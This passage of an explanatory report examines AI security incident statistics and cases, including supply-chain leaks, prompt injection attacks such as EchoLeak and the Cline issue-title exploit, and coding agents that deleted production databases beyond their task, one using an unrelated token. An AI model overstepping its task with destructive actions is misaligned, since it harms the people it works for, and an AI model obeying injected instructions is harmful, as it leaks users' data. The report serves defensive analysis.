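1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87 / 600) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points

The true rate would then probably lie between about 10% and 16%. But IBM warns that margins of error "can't be applied" to its non-statistical sample. It also believes the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes, and it did not test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that took part.

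A much bigger problem is that every organisation in the study had suffered a data breach, so 13% is the share of breached organisations whose AI was involved. The rate for all firms would be 13% multiplied by the share of firms that suffer such a breach in a year. If that share were one in ten, a number chosen only for illustration, 1.3% of all firms would have an AI-related breach in a year.

The sample also leaves out many AI incidents. The 2025 study covered breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records, so it would not include an assistant that emailed one customer's medical report to another customer, or an agent that deleted a database without exposing any data. Someone who reads 13% as the risk to an average firm will overstate the risk of a large AI-related breach, and may still underestimate how often smaller incidents happen.

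The size of the rise between 2025 and 2026 is also uncertain. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the 2026 figure as 21%. The rise would be too big to put down to chance if both samples were random, but Ponemon recruits different organisations each year. Another 8% in 2025 did not know whether their breach had involved AI. If AI had been involved in all of those breaches, the 2025 figure would also have been 21%. Some real increase is likely because more firms now use AI.

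The other surveys mostly reached people who work with AI in large organisations. According to TechInformed, EMA surveyed firms with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Respondents to AvePoint's *The State of AI in 2026* (2026) worked in finance, healthcare and government, where they were responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes.

Many firms report using no AI. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, found in June 2026 that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology, as did 49% of those with 250 or more. True use is probably higher, because managers may not know about shadow AI. But a survey result near 90% cannot describe British firms as a whole unless most of the firms that say they use no AI are wrong.

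Firms can also report only the incidents they notice. In Gravitee's November survey, financial services firms had comparatively strong controls and also the highest incident rate, 66%. This may be because criminals prefer to attack banks, but firms that watch their agents closely will also find more incidents. Only one in eight of Gravitee's respondents could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier. In HiddenLayer's survey, 31% of respondents did not know whether they had had an AI breach ("over a third" in the press release), and 53% admitted withholding breach reports for fear of a backlash. If a survey drops "don't know" answers or counts them as "no", its incident rate will be too low.

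For a large firm that runs agents, EMA's 29% is probably the most useful of these figures, because it refers to actual harm and not just to something going wrong. But it comes from a survey of 202 people, done for a company that sells agent protection. It also has no stated period, so it can't be used as the chance of an incident next year.

### Shadow AI and other figures that changed on the way to the press

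IBM's best-known shadow AI figure comes from a question in its 2025 study of 600 breached organisations: "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?" About 120 organisations (20%) said yes, 69% said no and 11% were unsure. IBM's text describes the 20% in one place as having suffered a breach "due to" these incidents, and in another attributes 20% of breaches to them, but IBM did not ask in this question whether the incidents had caused breaches.

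The figure for 2026 is reportedly 43%. IBM left it out of the press release, and secondary accounts disagree about what it is a percentage of:

- Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, applies it to breached organisations.
- Cybersecurity Dive applies it to security incidents.
- Callahan, in *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches*, applies it to "all security breaches".

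Mills's version is the most likely, assuming Ponemon kept the question from 2025. In that case, about 259 of the 602 breached organisations had at least one security incident involving shadow AI. This does not mean shadow AI caused 43% of breaches, or that 43% of all firms had such an incident. The doubling could come partly from firms looking harder for unapproved tools.

Journalists have misreported the cost figures too. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives the global average cost of a breach in 2026 as $4.99 million; the 2025 average was $4.44 million. Security Management gave the 2026 average as $6 million and the 2025 average as $4.99 million. The $6 million is the average for breaches in which the attackers used AI, for example to fake a colleague's voice on the phone. Confusingly, IBM gives the same average for model inversion attacks, which target the victim's own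 AI.

Growth figures can mislead when the base changes. IBM reported that AI-enabled attacks rose 56% in 2026, which matches a rise from 16% to 25%. But the 2025 report described the 16% as a share of all breaches, while the 2026 press release described the 25% as a share of malicious breaches. Only 51% of breaches in the 2025 study were malicious, so if IBM's wording is exact in both years, AI-enabled attacks fell from about 31% of malicious breaches to 25%. The wording is probably loose in one of the two years, but the 56% is not a reliable basis for planning until IBM clarifies which breaches it counted.

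### Why surveys disagree about causes

HiddenLayer's respondents most often named malware hidden in public model and code repositories as the source of AI-related breaches, at 35%. These repositories are websites where developers share models and software. In IBM's 2026 study, the leading causes, at 27% each, were cloud misconfiguration (unsafe settings on rented servers or storage) and compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins. An API is an interface through which one program uses another.

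The two lists may describe many of the same events. Suppose a developer at the insurer downloads a plug-in from a public repository, and it contains malware that steals claims from a storage folder someone left open. HiddenLayer's respondent would probably choose repository malware, while IBM's could choose a compromised plug-in, a cloud misconfiguration or both. IBM's labels have also changed, so the same sort of incident can look like a supplier problem one year and an integration problem the next. In 2025 IBM put compromised apps, APIs and plug-ins under "supply chain", which came first with 30%.

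In 2025, IBM let respondents choose more than one cause, and the percentages for its five published causes added up to 107%. If it did so again in 2026, the two leading causes together could apply to between 27% and 54% of the affected firms, depending on how many chose both.

These rankings also rest on very few firms. The causes in the 2025 study came from the 78 organisations with an AI-related breach:

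| Cause in IBM's 2025 study | Share | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supply chain (apps, APIs and plug-ins) | 30% | 23 |
| Model inversion | 24% | 19 |
| Model evasion (inputs altered to fool a model) | 21% | 16 |
| Prompt injection | 17% | 13 |
| Data poisoning | 15% | 12 |

First and second place differ by about four firms. IBM's 27% for 2026 represents about 34 of the roughly 126 affected organisations. Even if those organisations were a random sample, the margin of error would be nearly eight points, about the same as the gap between IBM's figure and HiddenLayer's 35%.

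The results suit the sponsors' commercial interests. HiddenLayer sells a product that checks models before firms deploy them, and IBM sells data security software and services for cloud systems. A sponsor can influence the results without inventing anything, by choosing which causes to list, how finely to divide them and which finding to lead the press release with. If a questionnaire has one option for "malware in public repositories" but splits access problems into four, malware will tend to rank higher. Respondents may also be guessing, since many firms cannot reconstruct what happened.

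IBM's view that familiar weaknesses cause many AI-related breaches is plausible, but its survey is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because an incident can have more than one cause. If hidden text in a letter makes an insurer's AI assistant leak another customer's file, the leak depends on both the model's weakness and the assistant's loose permissions.

IBM also found similar incident rates for open-source models and models from outside vendors, and takes this to mean that how a firm manages a model matters more than where the model came from. Its 2025 report had given only the share of incidents by source, with 29% involving AI that a vendor ran as an online service and 26% involving open-source models. To tell from these shares which is riskier, one would also need to know how many firms use each.

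### Case records and public databases

Surveys depend on memory and on what people choose to admit. Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*, most recently published in 2026, instead uses case records from incident responders, law enforcement and other contributors. Verizon counts a breach only if someone confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party, whereas IBM also counts events that *potentially* put records at risk. Case records are good for questions that documents can answer, such as the size of a ransom payment. Sentra (2026), a data security vendor, quotes a median payment of $139,875 from Verizon's latest edition.

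Verizon's method has its own gaps. An incident that a firm handled quietly may never reach a contributor. An investigator may record a stolen password without noting that an AI agent was using it, so the case will not be counted as an AI incident. The contributors can also change from year to year, and case files do not cover firms that had no incident.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI, based largely on news reports. It added 179 incidents between August and October 2026, according to Mills, and the largest category was agents acting on outside systems without authorisation. Anyone can trace an entry to the original reports, which is impossible with an anonymous survey response. But newspapers prefer dramatic failures at well-known companies, and a rise in entries could mean more incidents, more press interest or more volunteers adding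 them. Many entries also concern safety or bias rather than security.

Automated collection also introduces errors. The OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to find and summarise news about AI incidents. One of its entries, *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026), is based on an article about a survey in which 32% of organisations had suffered API-related breaches. Anyone counting the monitor's entries would count that survey as an incident.

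MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, is a catalogue of techniques that attackers can use against AI systems, with case studies. Some of the case studies describe demonstrations by researchers rather than real crimes. A security team can use ATLAS to check whether it has overlooked a type of attack, but the number of case studies for a technique does not show how often attackers use it.

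### Keeping an incident register

A firm can learn more about its risk from a good record of its own events than from any of these surveys. The record can be a spreadsheet, as long as one named person maintains it.

1. Decide what goes in. Include attacks on AI systems, leaks through them and harmful unauthorised actions by them, with near misses in a separate class. Keep ordinary wrong answers in a quality log unless they cause one of these. "Unauthorised" should mean outside the task, even if the agent's login allowed the action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* makes the same distinction: a valid credential may let an agent into a system without authorising everything it might do there.

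2. Save the evidence on the first day. Note when the event began, when and how someone discovered it, which system and model version it involved, who owns the system and whether the firm had approved it. Copy the prompts and tool calls before the logs expire. In EMA's survey, 46% could not easily produce a complete record of an agent's activity over the previous 30 days, so the firm should try this once before it needs to.

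3. Grade the outcome and the certainty separately. The outcome might be "blocked", "near miss", "harm" or "breach", and the certainty "confirmed", "suspected" or "unknown". This would have prevented the confusion between Gravitee's two figures. For a breach, record how many people's data it exposed.

4. Choose one entry point, then list every weakness that contributed. For the claimant's letter, the entry point is prompt injection and the contributing weakness is an account that can open every file. Add a yes-or-no answer to whether the same event could have happened with ordinary software. After a year or two, that column will help to show whether the firm needs specialist AI controls or better general ones.

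5. Record the response, including staff hours, outside costs and the time it took to cut off the system's access. Many firms have no idea how long that would take. In ISACA's *AI blind spot at the heart of enterprise risk*, a poll of European specialists by a professional association, 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during an incident, and only 21% said they could do it within half an hour. ISACA also found that 71% of organisations had not run an exercise for responding to AI incidents, according to Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*. A firm can time an exercise and enter the result, marked as a drill.

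6. Count the systems as well as the incidents. Each month, write down how many AI systems and agents were running and roughly how many tasks they handled. Four incidents among ten agents would be alarming, while four among 500 might not be.

7. Check the classifications every quarter. Ask a second person to classify some of the entries without seeing the first person's answers, and tighten the definitions where they disagree. If a definition changes, reclassify the old entries too, or the trend will be meaningless.

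A year with no recorded incidents is only weak evidence that a firm's incident rate is low. If incidents occur independently at a steady average of three a year, about one year in twenty will still have none.

The firm may also have missed some incidents. It can estimate how many by planting harmless test events, such as a letter with a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a particular word to its summary, and counting how many staff record in the register. If staff record six out of ten planted events and six real ones in the same year, the number of real incidents is probably closer to ten. Real attackers try harder to hide than testers do, so ten may be too low.

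## Incidents that arrive through suppliers, connected software and staff

A firm's data can leak without anyone attacking the firm's own systems. Much of that data is held in the model supply chain, which is the outside models, datasets, code libraries, plug-ins and services a firm uses to build its AI systems. Staff also send data out themselves. The cases below cover four routes: downloaded models and code, connected applications, unapproved chatbots, and stolen keys.

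### Models and code from public repositories

A model file needs to contain little more than numbers, but many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in method for writing objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which can include calling a named function. Normally that function builds an array of numbers, but an attacker can instead name one that runs operating system commands. Those commands run as soon as someone loads the file, before anyone uses the model. PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building models, has long used pickle inside its files.

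Safer formats include safetensors, whose files contain only blocks of numbers and a header giving each block's name, shape and position, so they cannot express a function call. In 2025 PyTorch took a different approach and made its loader refuse all but a short list of harmless functions by default. In earlier versions, users had to turn this restriction on, and a flaw let a crafted file bypass it, so it matters which version a firm runs.

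A safe file format protects only against code in the weights file. Some models come with separate Python scripts that define their structure, and the loading software will run these scripts if the user turns on an option to trust them. The weights can also contain a backdoor, which no file format prevents.

Scanners check a pickle file's instructions, without running them, against a list of functions known to be dangerous. They can miss a harmful function that isn't on the list, and they can fail on a file that is damaged or packed in an unusual way. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two such models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. The files were deliberately broken, but a computer runs pickle instructions in order, so the malicious ones ran before the loader reached the error. Hugging Face's scanner did not flag either file as unsafe.

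Model repositories can be targets too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion in which an autonomous AI agent system gained access to some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models.

The best-documented recent case involved an attack on code rather than on a model. Cursor runs a marketplace for add-ons to its code editor, including an extension that adds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On 29 October 2026 an attacker replaced copies of this extension with malicious ones. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the marketplace distributed the malicious copies for about 11 hours, to at most 5,000 users.

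The altered extension tried to let the attacker log in to the user's computer remotely. It added the attacker's key to the list of accepted logins, then tried to open an outgoing connection to the attacker's server, which many firewalls allow. On most machines it could not turn on remote login, because that requires administrator rights the extension did not have. It still sent the attacker the machine's details, and it installed scripts that kept running after the user removed the extension.

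The first sign a user could find was a new key in the list of accepted logins. Its label, "svc-telemetry", could easily be mistaken for the name of routine software. The damage seems to have been modest, mainly because the attacker made mistakes. A coding tool on a developer's machine can often reach source code and company passwords, so Cursor told affected users to replace every credential accessible from the machine.

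The attacker changed only Cursor's cache, which holds the copies of extensions that Cursor serves to users. The public registry from which Cursor copies them never held the malware, so Cursor would have detected the swap if it had compared each cached file with the registry's version before serving it. A customer could have protected itself by waiting a day or two before installing new copies of extensions, but waiting also delays security fixes.

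Libraries for building models face the same risk. Attackers had earlier compromised PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, in a campaign that spread through software packages (Read and McCarthy, 2026, *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*). Read and McCarthy work at Wiz, which sells cloud security.

### Connected applications with standing access

Many AI products are useful only if they can access a firm's other software. A sales chatbot, for example, needs to add new contacts to the customer database. An administrator clicks "allow", and the database issues the chatbot's maker a token, a string of characters that works like a password. The maker can usually renew it for months without anyone logging in again. Multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, does not prevent misuse of the token, because using the token requires no login.

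The chatbot's maker holds such tokens for all its customers. Someone who steals them can enter each customer's database as the chatbot, with whatever permissions its administrator granted.

Drift is a website chatbot owned by the sales software company Salesloft. An intruder got into Salesloft's code repository in the spring of 2025 and later took customers' access tokens from Drift's cloud account. For about ten days in August, the intruder used the tokens to copy records from the Salesforce databases of more than 700 organisations, then searched the records for passwords and keys to other systems.

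Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was one of the victims and published a detailed account. The attacker had copied the text of its customer support cases. Cloudflare searched that text, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them, though it had seen no suspicious use of them. It learned of the problem from its suppliers about a week after the theft. The first sign in its own logs was unfamiliar activity from the Drift connection, through which the attacker explored how the database was organised for several days before copying anything in bulk.

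Okta, which sells login software, also used Drift, and the attacker tried Okta's token too. Okta had configured Salesforce to accept that token only from Drift's own network addresses, so the attempt failed. This contrast with the breached firms is probably the best evidence in this area for any single control, because the attacker and method were the same and the main known difference was the restriction. Narrower permissions would also have reduced the damage at those firms, since a chatbot that records sales contacts seldom needs to read old support cases.

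Similar thefts followed in 2026. In April, Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, announced a breach. An unsigned post, *Vercel Confirms Security Incident Originating from Third-Party AI Tool Compromise*, traces it to an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. Someone at the tool's maker had reportedly downloaded a script for the game Roblox that contained password-stealing malware. These details need better confirmation, but the breach did affect Vercel's customers. One of them, AI Stats, reported in its *Security Notice* (2026) that it had replaced its internal credentials as a precaution and advised its own customers to replace theirs.

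In May, Braintrust, whose software tests and monitors AI applications, told customers to replace the keys they use to pay for AI models. SecurityWeek reported that hackers had broken into a cloud account where Braintrust probably kept those keys. Braintrust discovered the break-in after someone reported suspicious behaviour.

### Data that staff paste into chatbots

When a claims handler at an insurer pastes a file into a personal chatbot account, the text goes to the chatbot company's servers and usually stays in the account's history. Depending on the settings, the chatbot company may also train models on it. The insurer has no contract covering that account, cannot delete the text, and loses access to it if the handler leaves for a competitor.

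The best-known example is from Samsung's semiconductor division, where Korean newspapers reported three leaks within about three weeks in the spring of 2023. One engineer pasted source code into ChatGPT to find a bug, another pasted code for spotting faulty equipment, and a third submitted a meeting transcript to get minutes. The division had recently given staff permission to use ChatGPT, so the employees were entering material they should not have into a permitted tool, which is not shadow AI in the strict sense.

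Samsung first limited the length of prompts and then, in May, banned generative AI tools on company devices. It told staff in a memo that data on outside servers was hard to retrieve and delete. There is no public evidence that a competitor got the code. In such cases, the firm typically loses control of the data and cannot tell whether anyone has misused it.

In a 2025 Gartner survey of 175 employees, 57% said they used personal AI accounts for work, and 33% said they had entered sensitive information into tools their employer had not approved. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. Respondents may also have hidden what they did or disagreed about what counts as sensitive. The survey shows that the behaviour is common, but it does not count incidents, and most of the employees who entered sensitive information may never have caused any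 harm.

The first sign that staff are putting the firm's data into a chatbot is usually network traffic from a work computer to the chatbot's website. An employee who uses a phone will not leave that trace, and a ban probably pushes some people towards their phones. A better control is an approved assistant that is good enough for staff to prefer. It should be on business terms that rule out training on the firm's data, and staff should have a short list of what they must never enter. Software that blocks pasting can help with the remaining cases.

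### Stolen keys and misconfigured cloud services

A program that uses a rented model identifies itself with an API key, a password-like string. Developers often store keys in environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. Anyone who can read those settings can use the model at the owner's expense. Cloud misconfiguration makes such misuse easier or more damaging, for example when a key permits far more than its owner needs.

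Security specialists call the theft of paid model access "LLMjacking", after large language models, and thieves resell the access they steal. *LLMjacking* (Marc David, 2026), a security engineer's summary of research by Google, describes a service that charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of models. Google believes the service runs on stolen keys. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes the same research, which found that costs to victims exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million in total at some organisations.

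Read and McCarthy followed one key stolen from a supplier. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, the thief tested the key with a single request from a home internet address. Over the next four days the thief made only a few requests, probably to check that the key still worked. The thief then tested which models the key could reach and began using it heavily, making about 800,000 requests over the next 30 hours, or roughly seven a second, before someone shut it off. About 90% of the requests succeeded. The key's settings allowed requests to go to data centres around the world, which spread the load and kept most of them under the usual limits.

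The first sign was therefore that single request from a home address. It should have stood out, because the supplier's own servers had previously used the key heavily, and the owner had four days to act on it. A rule that accepted the key only from the supplier's network would have blocked even this test request. The owner could also have set a spending limit, since a thief spending $100,000 a day spends about $4,200 an hour, and a firm that checks its AI bill monthly will find out far too late.

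#### The Fireworks AI breach

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October 2026 that an intruder was using its internal credentials. The intruder had read environment variables that held customers' keys. At first, Fireworks had no evidence that the intruder had accessed customers' datasets or models. On 9 November it said that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and unfinished models. *Fireworks AI Breach* (Marc David, 2026) compares the public statements of the companies involved.

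By then there had been a second intrusion, on 24 October, in which an attacker used a breach at a cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines. The attacker took tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to an unnamed source in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks linked the intrusion to a criminal group that sells stolen model access. It has not said how the intruder first got the credentials.

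Three customers traced incidents of their own to Fireworks, although no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all three.

Uber had built a cloud storage area for Fireworks that held data from drivers' licences. On 7 October, the day after Fireworks found the misuse, an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read this data. Uber's alerts did not go off, perhaps because the login looked like the supplier's normal work. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. Fireworks might have prevented this theft if it had suspended all its access to customers' systems on 6 October, or warned Uber at once.

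Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area of "traces", records of what its coding agent had done for users who had not switched on Privacy Mode. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* sets out what the attacker did with it:

1. The attacker copied the traces, most of them from 2025.
2. A few traces contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed. Fewer than 0.01% of customers had keys exposed in this way.
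3. Some of these credentials opened online tools that Cursor itself used, where the attacker found old source code, customer support emails and more credentials.
4. One of the stolen credentials gave access to the marketplace cache, where the attacker planted the malicious Claude Code extension.

Cursor says its monitoring detected the unauthorised activity, but does not say when. The damage went well beyond the stolen data, because the company disabled some of its services, replaced all the credentials used in its internal systems and redeployed its production software. The attacker needed only a few usable passwords, so removing 99% of the secrets from the traces might not have been enough. Deleting traces once Fireworks had finished with them would have worked better, as would accepting the key only from Fireworks' network. Cursor has since tightened such network restrictions and extended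 its searches for stored secrets.

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to sort customers' AI chats by topic so that administrators could see how their staff used AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that attackers obtained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces. Most transcripts had no label identifying the writer, but any name or password typed into a chat would still be there. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) adds that Notion later reported exposed keys to other companies' services.

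Fireworks had promised in its contract not to keep Notion's data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, quotes Notion's admission that "data was retained" anyway, and points out that such a promise does not technically prevent a supplier from keeping data. Notion could have reduced the damage by removing passwords and names before sending the chats to Fireworks.

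The first warning was also misleading. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion about a small dataset that turned out to contain only artificial test data. Notion disconnected Fireworks by the next morning anyway, and learned on 6 November that customer data might be involved. Notion's customers first heard of the incident by email on 9 November, a week after Fireworks first warned Notion. Under EU law, customers whose chats contained personal data then had 72 hours to report the breach to a regulator, unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk. A firm whose employees used Notion AI exactly as it intended could still have lost data through a company it had never heard of.

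### Whether anything was specific to AI

The table asks of each case whether it could have happened with ordinary software.

| Case | Possible without AI? | What AI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious model files | Yes; pickle is an old Python risk | People may treat a model as data when it can act as a program |
| Cursor's extension | Yes | Records of an agent's work supplied the first passwords |
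| Drift | Yes | Almost nothing; any application with the same token would have done |
| Samsung | Yes, for example with an online translator | A chatbot is useful for far more kinds of confidential text |
| Uber | Yes | Nothing that the public accounts mention |
| Notion | Partly | Chats hold candid material that staff might not put in a document |
| Stolen model access | Partly; thieves have long stolen computing power | Model access is easy to resell, and the bill grows within hours |

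None of these incidents required prompt injection or any other way of tricking a model. In each case, the control that would have mattered most was a familiar one: checking that a file is genuine, limiting where a key works, keeping less data or giving staff an acceptable tool. This supports the view that a firm's existing security team should deal with its AI suppliers. These cases can't show how common such incidents are compared with attacks on models, because this section includes only incidents that came through suppliers or staff.

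AI has changed what is worth stealing. Companies kept almost no agent traces or chat transcripts a few years ago, and a security team may leave them out when it lists its sensitive databases. Suppliers of AI services also hold many customers' keys in one place. Read and McCarthy counted at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October 2026, and added three more in early November. One of the nine, Zeabur, is closing down because of its breach.

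Some of the attackers may also have used AI. Fireworks and two of the other platforms reported signs of an "agent swarm", meaning many AI agents working on the attack together. That would help explain the campaign's speed, but the keys would have been just as exposed to a patient human intruder.

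## Incidents caused through a model's inputs or an agent's powers

Unlike the supplier incidents, some incidents depend on an attacker tricking a model, and in others an agent does damage without any attacker. Firms have documented fewer of these, and several of the best-known cases turned out less harmful than they first looked. The harm depended mostly on what the agent, or the system around it, had permission to do.

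### When prompt injection can steal data

An agent that reads an outsider's text may follow instructions hidden in it, because the model cannot reliably distinguish them from its operator's instructions. Whether this leads to data theft depends on the design of the whole system. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the software developer Willison (2025) describes a "lethal trifecta" of conditions: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out.

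The fictional insurer's assistant meets all three, since it reads claimants' letters, opens claim files and sends email. Removing any one of them limits the harm:

- Outside text: the assistant could read only documents that staff wrote. This would suit an assistant that answers questions about holiday policy, but it is no use for claims.
- Private data: least privilege would let the assistant open only the claimant's own file while it reads the letter. Hidden text could then leak little that the claimant doesn't already know, apart from internal notes such as a suspicion of fraud.
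- A way out: the assistant could draft emails and leave the handler to send them. This works only if the handler reads the drafts and checks the address.

The last condition is the hardest to remove completely, because email is only one way to send data out. When a browser loads an image, it requests the image's web address from the server that hosts the image, and that address can contain other text. So an attacker who controls a server may only need the assistant to display an image from it, with the stolen data added to the end of the address.

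EchoLeak was a flaw of this type in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a firm's emails and files. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions for Copilot to put private data into a web address. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the search could bring that email into the prompt along with private documents. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how one email got past both Microsoft's detector for prompt injection and its removal of outside links, without the employee having to click on anything.

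Researchers at Aim Labs found EchoLeak and demonstrated an attack, but nobody has documented a theft. They told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker had accessed customers' data. Outsiders can't easily check that statement, but there is no public evidence against it. Customers could not have repaired the flaw themselves during those four months, but a firm that kept outside email out of Copilot's searches would have been much safer, even without knowing about the flaw.

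The three conditions cover only the theft of data. An agent that cannot send anything out may still delete files or give its user a false summary, and an agent with no private data may still be able to spend money. The security company Zscaler found live web pages aimed at agents that can spend money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes one that imitated the documentation of a Python library. It told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to pay.

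Zscaler then ran its own agent against the scam sites with 26 different models, and the agent made the payment with four of them. According to SC Media, the attacker's wallet had received some money, but no payment of the amount requested on the page. This suggests that the page had few or no victims. A Zscaler researcher told SC Media that the attacker may have set a low price to stay under agents' spending limits. If so, a list of approved payees would protect a firm better than a cap on each payment.

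Criminals have also started to put hidden instructions in ordinary phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. This finding doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

Unwanted instructions can also come from a reputable company. Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider, sent AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' own operating instructions. It called this an anti-abuse measure and said in December that it would stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). A firm should therefore treat its suppliers' responses as outside text, which many systems probably aren't designed to do.

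### Cline, a prompt injection case with victims

The clearest recent case with real victims involves Cline, which makes a coding agent. In December 2025 Cline set up an AI model to sort the issues (bug reports) filed on its public GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the model could run commands on the machine that processed it, so an attacker could write an issue title that made the model run the attacker's commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares this to "giving every GitHub user shell access", the ability to run commands.

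The model could read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. However, the process that sorted issues shared a cache, a store of files kept for reuse, with the process that built Cline's nightly releases. Someone who controlled the first process could plant files that the second would later run, and the second held the credentials for publishing Cline's software. A review of the model's own permissions would probably have missed this risk, because the dangerous permission belonged to another process.

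The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until he published it on 9 February, 39 days later, and then removed the vulnerable process within about half an hour. It also tried to replace its credentials, but deleted the wrong publishing token and left the exposed one active. The management page it used to check the deletion showed no active tokens.

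On 17 February someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent they had not asked for. The attacker could just as easily have published malware. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, by the security company StepSecurity, reports roughly 4,000 downloads of the altered version. Automated systems download packages too, so fewer than 4,000 people may have been affected. Cline says that nobody took any user data.

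The evidence that the thief got the token through prompt injection is strong but circumstantial. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a reconstruction of the attack, records that an account called "glthub-actions" opened and closed several test issues in a period ending on 31 January. The account's name imitates one of GitHub's own. In a statement listed by the AI Incident Database, Khan says he tested the attack only on a copy of Cline's code, so someone else presumably opened the test issues.

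Most of the remedies are familiar. Cline now publishes with short-lived credentials tied to one recorded build, so there is no long-lived token to steal. When it replaces a credential, it also tests that the old one no longer works. The change specific to AI is that Cline removed the issue-sorting model and will allow any future one only to read, not to run commands. Cline would have prevented the incident if somebody had read the inbox, since Khan's report arrived almost seven weeks before the attack.

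### Agents that exceed their task

On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. Production is the live system that customers use, as opposed to staging, a copy for testing. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

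The agent was doing a routine task in staging when a credential did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains at Railway, its hosting company. Railway also accepted the token for deleting volumes, including production ones, and the agent deleted the volume in nine seconds without being asked for confirmation.

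By Saturday morning, customers were arriving at rental desks that had no record of their bookings. The most recent backup Crane could see was three months old, so he and his clients rebuilt reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data. Its reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane about the command and the token but disputes some of his other claims. Crane wrote that the access of Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab says that tokens with narrower access existed and that PocketOS's token had access to the whole account, although he concedes that Railway's design made this the easiest choice. Crane also thought the backups had been deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site and that the deletion only made the backups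 look unavailable.

Even the narrowest token PocketOS could have chosen for managing production domains might still have been able to delete production data. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit access to a workspace, project or environment, while Crane wanted to limit which operations a token could perform. The fix Railway made that week is more reliable. Its website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and now its API does too.

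Crane's project had written rules against destructive actions, and Cursor had its own. Both sets of rules were text in the model's prompt, so they influenced the agent's actions but could not block them. Crane also emphasizes the agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of the cause, and the record of the agent's commands is better evidence. When someone asks a model why it acted, it writes a plausible explanation based on the conversation, which may not match what actually produced the action.

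A similar incident happened in July 2025 at Replit, another maker of coding agents. Its agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies while a user, Jason Lemkin, was testing it, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. If the database had enforced the freeze by denying the agent's account write permission, the deletion would have failed.

An AI tool can cause damage without an attacker or wide powers. Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, exposed more than 95,000 customers' email addresses after someone gave an AI tool a bad prompt. Chee (2026), in *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed*, draws on details that Singapore's privacy regulator published. The company sent its marketing emails in batches of 1,000 customers, so the mistake must have run through about 95 batches. Checking the first batch before sending the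 rest would have limited the leak to about 1% of its size.

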